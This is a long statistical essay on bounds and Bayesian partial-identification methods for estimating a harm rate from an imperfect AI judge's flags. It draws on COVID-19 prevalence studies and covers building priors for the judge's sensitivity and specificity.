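In spring 2020, governments did not know how many people had been infected with COVID-19. Few people had taken a test, those who had were mostly ill, and the tests missed an unknown share of infections. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed that positive results were always right, that between 60% and 90% of negative results were right, and that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people.

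Stoye kept the assumption about positive results but put limits on sensitivity, 0.70 to 0.95, which he took from the medical literature of the time. He also assumed that infection did not lower a person's odds of getting a test. These are the two sets of bounds on the share infected by 6 April 2020:

| | Manski and Molinari | Stoye |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.1%–51.7% | 0.1%–27.9% |
| New York | 0.8%–64.5% | 0.7%–58.3% |
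| Italy | 0.3%–51.0% | 0.2%–26.3% |

By 24 April, Stoye's range for Italy's infection rate was 0.3% to 16.9%. The range was very wide, mostly because so few people had been tested, but it ruled out some commentators' suggestion that the virus was about as deadly as influenza, which kills roughly one infected person in a thousand. Dividing the deaths by the largest possible number of infections gives a lowest possible fatality rate of 0.26%. Under the other set of assumptions, the lowest possible rate was 0.10%, which did not rule out the comparison with influenza.

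### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The economist Jerry Hausman objected to bounds at a conference in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) considers what might justify this remark. One possibility is that people cannot cope with uncertainty, but he finds the evidence weak, since people differ greatly in how they handle it. Another is that a single number makes decisions simpler. He grants this, but a simpler decision can be worse if the number is not credible.

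His main argument concerns what a narrower range costs. Under the heading of the Law of Decreasing Credibility, Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." For the developer's 300 flags, the trade looks like this:

| Assumption about the judge on live traffic | Harm rate |
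|---|---|
| None | 0%–100% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.50 | 0%–6.0% |
| Sensitivity at least 0.60, specificity at least 0.98 | 1.0%–5.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.60–0.95, specificity 0.98–1 | 1.1%–5.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.75–0.85, specificity 0.985–0.995 | 1.8%–3.4% |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.99 | 2.5% |

Only the last two rows put the harm rate below the developer's limit of 4%, and both require the judge to perform almost as well on live traffic as it did on the validation set. Manski recommends starting with assumptions weak enough to be credible and then showing what stronger ones would add. Readers can then use the last row whose assumptions they find credible. Stoye does this with his infection bounds. If infected people had at least five times the odds of being tested that uninfected people had, the upper bound for Italy falls from 16.9% to 5.1%, but he regards that assumption as restrictive.

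This defence is sound, but it does not help a developer who must decide whether the rate is below 4% when the bounds are 1.1% and 5.0%. Manski and Molinari faced the same complaint about their infection bounds. They replied that they saw no credible basis for stronger assumptions and that better data were a more satisfactory way to narrow the range.

The developer may be able to get better data with little effort. Suppose people read the 300 flagged conversations and confirm that 200 are harmful. Harmful flagged conversations are then 2% of the total. This share equals θ·Se, so θ = 0.02/Se, and the estimate no longer depends on specificity, which was the larger source of uncertainty. With sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.95, the harm rate lies between 2.1% and 3.3%, below the limit. This conclusion depends on the assumed minimum sensitivity, which the developer can test by having people read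 a random sample of the conversations that the judge did not flag. A sample of 500 would contain on average about seven harmful conversations if sensitivity were 0.60, and fewer than one if it were 0.95.

### Are the limits priors in disguise?

The opposite complaint is that bounds only appear to avoid subjective judgement, because somebody chose 0.60 and 0.98 and a different choice would give a different answer. Stoye makes a version of this criticism against Manski and Molinari. Limits on how often a negative test result is right are partly limits on the infection rate itself. If at most 90% of negative results are right, then at least 10% of the people tested are infected, even if every result is negative. If as few as 60% may be right, the upper limit on the infection rate is at least 40%, whatever the data.

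They also implied that the test detected only 20% to 50% of infections in Illinois on 16 March, far below what medical studies reported, and nobody had checked this implication. Stoye prefers limits on sensitivity because they require no assumption about the infection rate and can be compared with published research.

A developer can make the same mistake with an AI judge by assuming that the share of passed outputs that are harmful is the same in live traffic as in the validation set. That share depends on how common harm is. In the validation set, 40 of the 1,030 outputs that the judge passed were harmful, or about 4%, but at a live harm rate of 2.5%, only about 0.5% of passed conversations are harmful. A limit on this share is safe only if it comes from live traffic, for example from people reading a random sample of passed conversations.

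Limits on sensitivity and specificity are still assumptions, and Stoye calls them prior information. They are weaker than a prior in that they do not treat a sensitivity of 0.80 as more probable than one of 0.61, but stronger in that they exclude a sensitivity of 0.59 completely. If the judge in fact caught half the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, the true harm rate would be 6%. The range of 1.1% to 5.0% would then be wrong, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. A prior that gave some weight to a sensitivity of 0.50 would have allowed for a harm rate of 6%.

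Stoye suggests computing the answer under a whole set of priors, as a compromise for people who find simple limits too coarse but do not want to commit to one prior. A developer who reports only the range discards any real evidence that some accuracies are more probable than others. But if the developer would favour the middle of the range only because it is the middle, a prior would add unsupported precision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that weak assumptions can win wide agreement where strong ones divide people. This matters for a safety claim because the developer has to persuade outsiders who may have quite different priors about its judge.

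## The Bayesian model and what its posterior settles on

A Bayesian analysis replaces hard limits on the judge's accuracy with probabilities. Before seeing the flags, the developer assigns a prior probability to each combination of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity. Bayes' rule then reweights the combinations by how well each predicts the flags. The posterior gives a probability that the harm rate is above 4%, which bounds cannot do. But that probability always depends partly on the prior, however many conversations the judge reads.

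### The model

If each conversation independently has probability p of getting a flag, the number of flags F among n conversations follows a binomial distribution:

F ~ Binomial(n, p), where p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

The validation set adds two binomial counts. The number of harmful outputs that the judge catches follows Binomial(200, Se), and the number of harmless outputs that it passes follows Binomial(1,000, Sp). The last parts of the model are a prior density f(θ) for the harm rate and a prior density g(Se, Sp) for the judge's accuracy, which might come from earlier tests or expert opinion.

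Multiplying the priors by the probabilities of the observed counts gives the posterior, up to a constant:

f(θ) · g(Se, Sp) · p³⁰⁰(1 − p)⁹⁷⁰⁰ · Se¹⁶⁰(1 − Se)⁴⁰ · Sp⁹⁹⁰(1 − Sp)¹⁰

With flat priors on all three unknowns, the 95% credible interval for the harm rate (an interval with 95% posterior probability) is about 1.4% to 3.3%. This is slightly lower than the 1.6% to 3.4% from the standard-error formula, because a flat prior on specificity acts like adding two harmless outputs to the validation set, one flagged and one passed, which raises the estimated false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%.

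This version of the model assumes that the judge is as accurate on live traffic as on the validation set. If the developer doubts this, the last two factors no longer apply as written, and g must represent the uncertainty about live accuracy. The rest of this analysis concerns that case.

### Computing the posterior

The posterior has no simple formula, so analysts usually draw a large sample from it by computer. A common method is a random walk through combinations of θ, Se and Sp. A rule for accepting each step makes the walk visit combinations in proportion to their posterior probability.

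Without validation counts, this method is slow because the combinations that give the same flag rate all fit the data equally well and form a long, curved ridge. With 10,000 conversations, the ridge is only about 0.17 percentage points thick, measured in flag rate, but it extends as far as the prior allows. A step much larger than the thickness usually lands off the ridge, and the walk rejects it. Small steps move along the ridge slowly, since the number needed to cross a distance grows with the square of that distance. With a hundred times as many conversations, the ridge is ten times thinner and the walk needs about a hundred times as many steps. If the analyst stops too early, the sample covers only part of the ridge and the reported interval is too short.

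A change of variables avoids the walk. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, recommends separating the quantities that the data determine directly from those about which the data provide no further information once the first are known. Here p is in the first group, and Se and Sp are in the second. The computer can draw p from its posterior, which is narrow and well behaved, draw Se and Sp from their prior, and calculate θ from the Rogan–Gladen formula. It discards any draw with θ below 0 or above 1 and gives the rest the weights derived next.

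### The posterior with unlimited flags

Suppose the judge reads so many conversations that p is known exactly. To find what remains uncertain, we rewrite the prior in terms of p, Se and Sp instead of θ, Se and Sp. For a fixed judge with positive J, θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J, so a small change in p corresponds to a change in θ that is 1/J times as large. A probability density must be multiplied by the same factor when we change variables. The prior density of p, Se and Sp is therefore

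g(Se, Sp) · f(θ) / J, with θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J

and it is zero where the implied θ lies outside the range 0 to 1. Knowing p fixes the first variable and leaves a distribution over the other two:

weight of (Se, Sp) ∝ prior weight of (Se, Sp) × prior density of the implied θ ÷ J

This is the posterior with unlimited flags. The data rule out pairs that could not produce the observed flag rate at any harm rate, such as those of any better-than-chance judge with a specificity below 0.97. The data also reweight the remaining pairs through f(θ)/J, but never narrow them to one.

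Dividing by J gives more weight to less accurate judges. If every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1 produces flag rates spread evenly from 0% to 60%. If those values are 0.95 and 0.98, the flag rates are spread evenly from 2% to 95%. The first judge's range is narrower, so a flag rate very close to 3% is 0.93/0.60, or 1.55, times as probable with the first judge as with the second.

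### Three possible judges

Suppose that only three pairs of error rates are possible and the prior on the harm rate is flat. The prior density of θ is then the same for all three pairs and cancels, so each posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight divided by J:

| Se, Sp | Implied θ | J | Posterior from equal prior weights | Posterior from prior weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
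| 0.95, 0.98 | 1.1% | 0.93 | 27% | 54% |
| 0.80, 0.99 | 2.5% | 0.79 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.60, 1 | 5.0% | 0.60 | 42% | 14% |

With equal prior weights, the posterior weights are proportional to 1/J, which is 1.08, 1.27 and 1.67 for the three pairs. The last is 42% of the total. With unequal prior weights, we multiply each value by its prior weight, which gives 0.6 × 1.08 = 0.65, 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.38 and 0.1 × 1.67 = 0.17. The last is now 14% of the total. The harm rate exceeds 4% only for the third pair, so the analyst with equal prior weights finds a 42% chance that the system breaches the developer's limit, while the analyst with unequal weights finds a 14% chance.

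More data will not bring these two analysts to agreement, although it does in most statistical problems where people start with different priors. The first analyst began with even odds between the third pair and the first, and the second began with odds of 1 to 6. The flags multiplied both odds by 1.55, so the first analyst's odds are still six times the second's. The 10,000 conversations have already brought the posteriors to the values in the table, and a million more would leave them there.

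Evidence about the judge's sensitivity would bring the analysts' estimates closer together. If people found 20 harmful live conversations without relying on the judge, and the judge had caught 16 of them, that result would favour a sensitivity of 0.80 over 0.60 by about 6 to 1.

The result also depends on the prior for the harm rate. A flat prior assigns a 96% chance to a harm rate above 4%, which few developers would believe about their own product. Suppose the first analyst keeps equal weights on the three judges but replaces the flat prior with a Beta(1, 30) distribution, which has its highest density at zero and an average of 3.2%. The chance that the harm rate is above 4% falls from 42% to 21%. A prior spread evenly from 0% to 10% would leave it at 42%, because the prior affects the answer only through its relative density at the three implied harm rates.

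### Credible intervals inside the bounds

Three possible judges are too few for a real analysis. Gustafson works through a continuous version in which sensitivity and specificity are each equally likely to take any value above a floor, and the harm rate is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With unlimited flags and the developer's floors of 0.60 for sensitivity and 0.98 for specificity, the possible harm rates run from 1.0% to 5.0%, the same range as the bounds.

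For these priors and a 3% flag rate, the posterior density climbs from zero at a harm rate of 1.0%, is nearly flat from 1.7% to 3.0%, and falls to zero at 5.0%. The density is low near the ends because harm rates there require both error rates to be close to their limits, and few pairs meet that condition. About 7% of the probability lies above 4%, and the 95% credible interval is 1.3% to 4.4%.

So even with unlimited data, the interval leaves out harm rates that the data and the floors allow. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that this happens in a broad class of problems where the data can only narrow a quantity to a range. In large samples, the shortest set with a given posterior probability excludes part of the estimated range, while conventional confidence sets extend beyond its ends. For the developer's floors and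 10,000 conversations, a confidence interval built from the bounds would run from about 0.7% to 5.5%.

The credible interval is misleading if the true harm rate is one of the values it excludes. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms on live traffic and catches 62% of harmful conversations. The true harm rate is then 4.8%, and with enough flags the 95% credible interval would miss it every time the developer repeated the study. If the true rate were 3%, the interval would contain it every time. Gustafson points out that, as the amount of data grows, the coverage of a credible interval in such a problem approaches either 0% or 100%, depending on the true value.

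The 95% figure holds as an average over the prior. If we draw harm rates and judges at random from the prior and generate flags for each, 95% of the resulting intervals contain the true harm rate, for any sample size and whether or not the model is identified. Gustafson also proves that, in the large-sample limit, the intervals still miss the true harm rate 5% of the time among cases with any particular flag rate. So an unexpectedly high or low flag rate does not by itself make the interval less reliable. The interval's reliability depends on whether the prior gives the right probabilities to the judges that could have produced that flag rate.

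The interval can also fail when the true harm rate is plausible, so the developer may not notice the failure. Under the flat prior, a harm rate of 4.8% is as probable as any other. The interval misses it because the judge has an unusual pair of error rates, which the developer cannot detect from the flags alone. Gustafson found something similar in a model of a clinical trial in which some patients did not take their assigned treatment. The interval often missed the true treatment effect when that effect was near the middle of its prior.

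### Using every prior at once

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into two parts. The first is the prior on the quantity that the data determine, here p, and its influence shrinks as flags accumulate. The second is the distribution of θ, Se and Sp for a given p, which the flags never change. They propose keeping a single prior for the first part, allowing every possible prior for the second within the assumed limits, and reporting the resulting range of posteriors.

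For the developer, this range matches the bounds. When p is 3%, a prior that puts all its weight on a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.98 gives a harm rate of 1.0%, and one that puts all its weight on a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1 gives 5.0%. Any other prior on the assumed region gives a weighted average of harm rates between these two, so the posterior means fill the interval from 1.0% to 5.0%. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove more generally that, in large samples, the set of posterior means converges to the identified set if that set has no gaps.

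Their method also gives the lowest and highest probability that any prior in the class can assign to a claim. The lowest is the posterior probability that the whole identified set satisfies the claim, and the highest is the posterior probability that at least part of it does. With 10,000 conversations and the developer's floors, the probability of a harm rate above 4% can range from 0% to nearly 100% depending on the prior, because the identified set almost certainly extends to both sides of 4%. But the probability of a harm rate above 6% is below 0.1% for every prior in the class, because a rate that high would require an underlying flag rate above 3.6%.

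The method also produces a robust credible region, the shortest interval that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, under every posterior in the class. For the running example, it is about 0.7% to 5.6%, almost the same as the confidence interval built from the bounds, although the reasoning is Bayesian. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the region has the right coverage for the whole identified set in large samples, under some technical conditions.

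### Whether a single posterior is informative or falsely precise

Bounds treat harm rates of 1.1% and 2.5% alike, which some Bayesians see as a waste of information. Gustafson (2010), in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*, examines how much the shape of the limiting posterior adds to the identified set in several models. Unlike methods that only find the set, the Bayesian approach also ranks the values within it. In the running example, a posterior could give little weight to harm rates near 5% if the developer knew that few judges miss almost 40% of harmful conversations while almost never raising a false alarm.

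Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, add that the usual alternative to a prior, treating uncertain quantities as known, is often itself a worse prior. An analyst who treats a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 as exact is in effect using a prior that puts all its weight on that pair. The resulting interval, 2.1% to 3.0%, quickly becomes unreliable if the judge's real accuracy differs. A posterior based on a spread of plausible accuracies would at least allow for that.

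They also argue that a prior need not be exactly right to be useful. In one simulation, they generated 500,000 studies of the link between an exposure and a disease, with most of the true effects close to zero. Standard confidence intervals had 95% coverage and an average length of 0.62. Bayesian intervals with the correct prior had the same coverage and an average length of 0.33. When the prior gave too little weight to near-zero effects, coverage rose to between 96% and 97%, and the intervals were still shorter than the standard ones. When the prior was overconfident that effects were near zero, coverage fell to about 90% in the worst case. These results are only partly reassuring about the developer's prior on the judge, because each simulated study measured its effect directly and so could partly correct a bad prior, which flags cannot do.

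Critics have long objected to treating these problems as ordinary Bayesian ones. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, disputes the view that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for Bayesians. He traces that view to a 1971 review by Dennis Lindley. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends the single-prior approach as a way to use prior information, but also makes clear that the data only locate the region and the prior determines everything within it.

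A prior that seems neutral can therefore determine the result. The uniform priors in Gustafson's model gave a 7% chance of a harm rate above 4%. They spread the judge's false-positive rate evenly from 0% to 2%, so a rate between 1% and 2% is ten times as probable as one between 0.1% and 0.2%. Another developer might consider those two ranges equally probable, reasoning that nobody knows even the order of magnitude. If we spread the false-positive rate evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 2% and leave the other priors unchanged, the chance of a harm rate above 4% rises to 26%. Both developers could call their priors uninformative, and the bounds are almost identical in the two cases.

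Macroeconomists often estimate the effect of an interest-rate change with models that assume only the direction of some effects, and then add a supposedly neutral prior. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of this kind, every 90% robust credible region they reported included zero. So with assumptions about direction alone, the conclusions of the usual analysis came largely from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes the same pattern in several other applications, and *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the full class of priors for this reason.

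The full class includes priors that put all their weight on the most extreme judge possible, which hardly anyone believes in, so the developer's probability of breaching the 4% limit could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig argue in *Estimation under Ambiguity* (2019) that both a single prior and complete ambiguity often misrepresent what researchers know, and they propose a class of priors between the two. In the three-judge example, a developer who considers both sets of prior weights and every mixture of them reasonable would report that the probability is between 14% and 42%.

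The 7% is informative if the prior on the judge came from tests of similar judges on similar traffic, but falsely precise if the prior merely looked neutral. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting the range over all priors alongside the usual posterior, so that readers can see how much the prior contributed. They do not say which approach researchers should prefer.

### Checks for reliance on the prior

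The simplest check is to rerun the analysis with ten times as many conversations and ten times as many flags. If the interval for the harm rate barely narrows, most of its width comes from uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, which depends on the prior or the validation data. The developer can do this with invented counts before running the judge, to see whether judging more conversations would be worth paying for.

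Another check is to replace the priors on the judge's sensitivity and specificity with fixed values, then repeat the analysis over a range of such values to see how the conclusion changes. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to sensitivity analysis in Bayesian causal inference, does this for studies that misclassify who was exposed to a treatment. In the running example, this check would show that if specificity is 1, the estimated harm rate exceeds 4% whenever sensitivity is below 0.75. The developer could then ask how likely a sensitivity below 0.75 is, which is easier to discuss than the shape of a joint prior.

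The developer can try many priors without rerunning the whole model for each one. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) addresses a similar problem, estimating how many companies misstate their accounts when regulators do not catch them all. Its method samples the identified part of the model once and reuses the sample for every prior on the rest. The developer can likewise draw a few thousand values of p once and combine them with each candidate prior.

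Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose measuring the prior's contribution as one minus the width of the ordinary credible interval divided by the width of the robust one. With unlimited flags and the uniform priors, the two widths are 3.1 and 4.0 percentage points, so the choice of prior removed about 22% of the width. The same choice set the probability of a harm rate above 4% at 7%, when it could otherwise have been anything between 0% and 100%. A developer with a fixed limit should therefore also report the range of probabilities that the harm rate exceeds it.

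Sometimes the flags contradict the model's assumptions, and a model that always returns a posterior can hide this. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) recommends calculating the posterior probability that the identified set is empty, meaning that no parameter values fit both the data and the assumptions. If a better-than-chance judge is assumed to have a specificity between 0.95 and 0.965, its flag rate must be at least 3.5%, so after 300 flags in 10,000 the probability of an empty set would be above 99%. The developer can detect this conflict only with a prior for the flag rate p that allows values below 3.5%, since a prior that excluded them would push the estimated harm rate towards zero instead.

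Simulation can show how a wrong prior would affect the intervals. Gustafson and Greenland suggest generating many artificial studies from a distribution that differs from the prior, computing the usual interval for each, and counting how many intervals contain the truth. The three-judge example can be done by hand. With prior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the range from 1.1% to 2.5% has 86% posterior probability. If the three kinds of judge were equally common, then among cases with a 3% flag rate, that range would contain the true harm rate only 58% of the time.

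Priors on parts of the model other than the judge can also matter. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Melbourne in which 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive. Their model included validation counts for the test, which had detected 97 of 102 known infections and correctly given negative results for 797 of 800 samples from before the pandemic. The estimated prevalence fell as they adjusted for more donor characteristics, such as postcode and age. It fell in the same way when they used the model to predict the sample itself, so differences between blood donors and the wider population could not explain the fall.

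They traced much of the problem to weak priors on the effects of those characteristics. As the model grew, these priors pulled the estimates for different groups more strongly towards each other, which changed the estimated specificity of the test and lowered the estimated prevalence. A developer who breaks harm rates down by topic or type of user could run into the same problem. Each time they add a variable to the model, they can compare the posterior for specificity with the validation counts to help detect it.

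## Building priors for sensitivity and specificity

The prior on the judge's accuracy still affects the estimated harm rate no matter how many conversations the judge labels, so the developer needs to base it on evidence. That evidence can be counts from earlier tests, expert opinion or published results for similar judges.

### Counts as a beta distribution

Analysts usually express uncertainty about a rate x with a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density between 0 and 1 is proportional to

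xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

A Beta(a, b) prior for the judge's sensitivity, x, has mean a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is flat. If the judge catches 160 of 200 harmful outputs, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by x¹⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰, which adds 160 to a and 40 to b. Starting from the flat prior, the distribution for sensitivity becomes Beta(161, 41), with a mean of 0.797 and a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.85. If the judge also correctly clears 990 of 1,000 harmless outputs, the same update from a flat prior gives Beta(991, 11) for specificity.

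Joseph and colleagues interpret Beta(a, b) as the information in a sample of a + b subjects, a of whom were positive. The flat Beta(1, 1) prior therefore counts as two extra outputs, one right and one wrong. Kuh and colleagues use only the validation counts, which here would give Beta(160, 40) and Beta(990, 10), with means of exactly 0.80 and 0.99. This works only if the judge has made at least one false positive and one false negative. The mental-health judge that caught all 6 cases in the Ash audit would get Beta(6, 0) for sensitivity, which is not a probability distribution.

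### Discounting old evidence

A Beta(161, 41) prior assigns a probability of about one in a thousand to a sensitivity below 0.70. This prior is reasonable for outputs like those in the validation set, but far too narrow if live conversations differ from them.

Wilson, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, turn earlier counts directly into a prior only when the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that knowing which study a case came from should not change our expectations. They planned a study of a test for pneumonia in patients on ventilators. In an exploratory study, the most promising biological marker had an estimated sensitivity of 0.93, but nobody yet knew which marker the final test would use. They therefore chose Beta(9.9, 1.1), which has a mean of 0.90 and counts only as much as data from 11 patients. A developer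 who has rewritten the judge's prompt since validating it is in a similar position.

A power prior discounts old evidence by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At a weight of one tenth, x¹⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰ becomes x¹⁶(1 − x)⁴, so 200 harmful outputs count as 20 and 1,000 harmless ones as 100. With a flat start, the two distributions are:

| | Full weight | Weight of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
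| Sensitivity | Beta(161, 41), mean 0.797 | Beta(17, 5), mean 0.773 |
| Specificity | Beta(991, 11), mean 0.989 | Beta(100, 2), mean 0.980 |

The chance of a sensitivity below 0.70 is now about one in five.

The weight of one tenth was arbitrary, but Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best weight. For a single rate measured on N old outputs, it is

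1 / (2ND + 1), where D = q·ln(q/r) + (1 − q)·ln[(1 − q)/(1 − r)]

Here q is the old rate, r is the new one, and D measures how far apart they are. If sensitivity falls from 0.80 on the validation set to 0.70 on live traffic, D is 0.026 and the best weight for the 200 harmful outputs is 0.09. If it falls to 0.60, the best weight is 0.03, so the 200 outputs should count as about five. A larger validation set would help little, because the discounted sample should never count as more than 1/(2D) outputs, which is about 19 when sensitivity falls to 0.70.

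To use the formula, the developer has to guess how far the judge's accuracy has drifted. The guess can be rough, since doubling the best weight makes results only slightly worse in Reznik's calculations, but giving full weight to a large, badly mismatched data set can be much worse than ignoring it. The formula also chooses the weight that best predicts new labelled data, which is not quite the same as estimating a harm rate from flags.

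Some analysts give the weight its own prior and estimate it from the data. The developer would need labelled live outputs to compare with the old ones, and the method would still tend to discount the old data too much. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) shows that the learned weight does not converge to one even when the two data sets agree, though it can approach zero when they conflict. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves a similar result for a broad family of regression models.

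### A flat prior on specificity is informative

The developer discounted the validation data to express doubt about the judge, but the effect on the specificity prior makes the system look safer. The 10 false alarms in the validation set now count as one, while the imaginary false alarm from the flat starting prior still counts in full. The resulting prior, Beta(100, 2), has an expected false-positive rate of 2/102, or about 2%, although the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless validation outputs. False alarms at that rate would account for about two thirds of the 3% flag rate. Putting the prior means into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of 1.4% instead of 2.5%.

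The size of this effect depends on the starting prior. Beta(½, ½) in this table is the Jeffreys prior, another common choice when an analyst wants the prior to have little influence:

| Start for both parameters | Specificity at a weight of one tenth | Expected false-positive rate | Harm rate from the prior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imaginary outputs | Beta(99, 1) | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Beta(½, ½) | Beta(99.5, 1.5) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
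| Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(100, 2) | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The flags reduce the gap because they rule out false-positive rates above 3% for a better-than-chance judge. With unlimited flags and a flat prior on the harm rate, the flat start gives a posterior mean harm rate of about 2.1% and about a 3% chance that the rate exceeds 4%. Removing the imaginary outputs, with nothing else changed, raises these figures to about 2.8% and 7%.

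The imaginary miss in the sensitivity prior distorts the estimate much less. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.773 while keeping specificity at 0.99 raises the estimated harm rate only from 2.5% to 2.6%. Specificity matters more because harm is rare. A flat prior on specificity makes a false-positive rate between 0% and 1% no more probable than one between 50% and 51%, which is a strong and implausible assumption about a judge that anyone would deploy.

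Flat priors had the same effect on real data from the Santa Clara antibody survey, where 1.5% of people tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter used them in their simplest model, along with validation data in which the test gave 2 false positives among 401 known negatives. The flat prior on specificity raises the expected false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.74%, or from a third of the positive rate to half of it. Their 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 1.8%, mostly because of uncertainty about specificity. They describe the flat priors as placeholders for better information. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the posterior for this survey has a second peak at zero prevalence, which the usual standard-error approximation can miss.

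The choice of starting prior matters less when there is more evidence about specificity. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that the survey team later collected 2,953 more measurements, bringing the test's record to 3,308 correct results on 3,324 known negatives. Adding one imaginary error to these data changes the estimated false-positive rate by only 0.03 percentage points. However, Gelman and Carpenter warn against simply pooling these results, because the error rates differed too much between studies. A developer can collect such evidence fairly easily, since almost any sample of live conversations consists mainly of harmless ones.

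### Turning experts' ranges into priors

When there are no suitable counts, the developer can ask people who know the judge. Joseph and colleagues did this for their survey of Cambodian refugees. With a panel of tropical-disease experts, and drawing on published studies, they set a 95% range for the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests. They then chose the beta distribution whose mean m was the centre of the range and whose standard deviation s was a quarter of its length. These two values determine the distribution, because

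a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

The range for the sensitivity of stool examination was 5% to 45%, so m = 0.25 and s = 0.10. This gives a + b = 0.1875/0.01 − 1 = 17.75. Multiplying by the mean gives a = 4.44, which leaves b = 13.31. The experts' opinion therefore had about as much weight as testing 18 people known to be infected.

| | Experts' 95% range | Beta prior | Equivalent sample | 95% interval after both tests |
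|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool examination, sensitivity | 5–45% | Beta(4.44, 13.31) | 18 | 22–44% |
| Stool examination, specificity | 90–100% | Beta(71.25, 3.75) | 75 | 91–99% |
| Blood test, sensitivity | 65–95% | Beta(21.96, 5.49) | 27 | 80–95% |
| Blood test, specificity | 35–100% | Beta(4.1, 1.76) | 6 | 36–95% |

The survey narrowed both sensitivities considerably but barely changed the experts' priors for the specificities. About three quarters of the 162 refugees were infected, so only about 39 uninfected people could provide information on specificity. The prior for the specificity of stool examination carried as much information as 75 uninfected people, so it outweighed the data. Joseph and colleagues note that when a disease is rare, the data instead contain little information about sensitivity. A developer looking for rare harms should expect the sensitivity prior to remain almost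 unchanged, even with a second judge.

When the researchers widened every prior range by 10 percentage points, the lower end of the 95% interval for prevalence fell from 52% to 41%, while the upper end stayed at 91%. The interval grew only downward partly because specificity cannot exceed 100%, so widening its range lowers the mean and implies more false positives. The developer would face the same problem. Widening the range for specificity from 98–100% to 96–100% moves its centre from 99% to 98%, which cuts the estimated harm rate from 2.5% to 1.3% if sensitivity is 0.80.

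Asking for quantiles avoids tying the prior's mean to its width. The developer could ask an expert for one false-positive rate that the live rate is equally likely to be above or below, and another that it has only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding. Answers of 0.7% and 2% correspond closely to a Beta(240, 2) prior on specificity. This prior carries as much weight as 242 labelled harmless outputs, so the developer can then ask whether the expert's opinion deserves that much. If not, the expert should move the two answers further apart.

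### Simulating flag rates from the prior

Experts may find it hard to judge a beta distribution, but they can usually say whether a flag rate looks plausible. The developer can draw a harm rate, a sensitivity and a specificity from their priors, calculate the flag rate, and repeat this thousands of times. With the discounted priors on the judge and a flat prior on the harm rate, only about 2% of the simulated flag rates are 3% or lower, because the flat prior has a mean harm rate of 50%. Replacing the flat prior with the Beta(1, 30) prior from the three-judge example raises that share to about 36%.

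Wilson and colleagues use the same idea to check whether a prior conflicts with new data. In the pneumonia study, 53 of 150 patients had the disease, which was at the 99th percentile of what the prior predicted. The test detected 51 of the 53, which was at the 76th percentile. They concluded that the prior on prevalence might need replacing, although they had built it from earlier counts without down-weighting them, assuming the patients were exchangeable.

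A plausible simulated flag rate does not confirm the prior on sensitivity, because many combinations of error rates produce a flag rate of 3%. If the developer adjusts the priors until they predict the observed flag rate and then updates them on the same flags, the analysis counts that evidence twice.

Software can also measure how strongly a result depends on the prior by making the prior slightly stronger or weaker and recalculating the posterior. *Building up to a hierarchical model*, a worked example on coronavirus testing, reports this check. Changing the strength of the prior affected the estimates of sensitivity and specificity about a hundred times as much as changing the weight of the data, and the software displayed the warning "potential strong prior / weak likelihood".

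### Dependence between the two error rates

The priors so far treat sensitivity and specificity as independent. Wilson and colleagues defend this for a test with a fixed threshold, because researchers measure the two rates on separate groups of people. The same argument applies to the developer's validation counts. But live traffic can differ from the validation data in ways that change both rates at once. If the judge flags live conversations more readily, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. If live conversations are harder to classify, both may fall.

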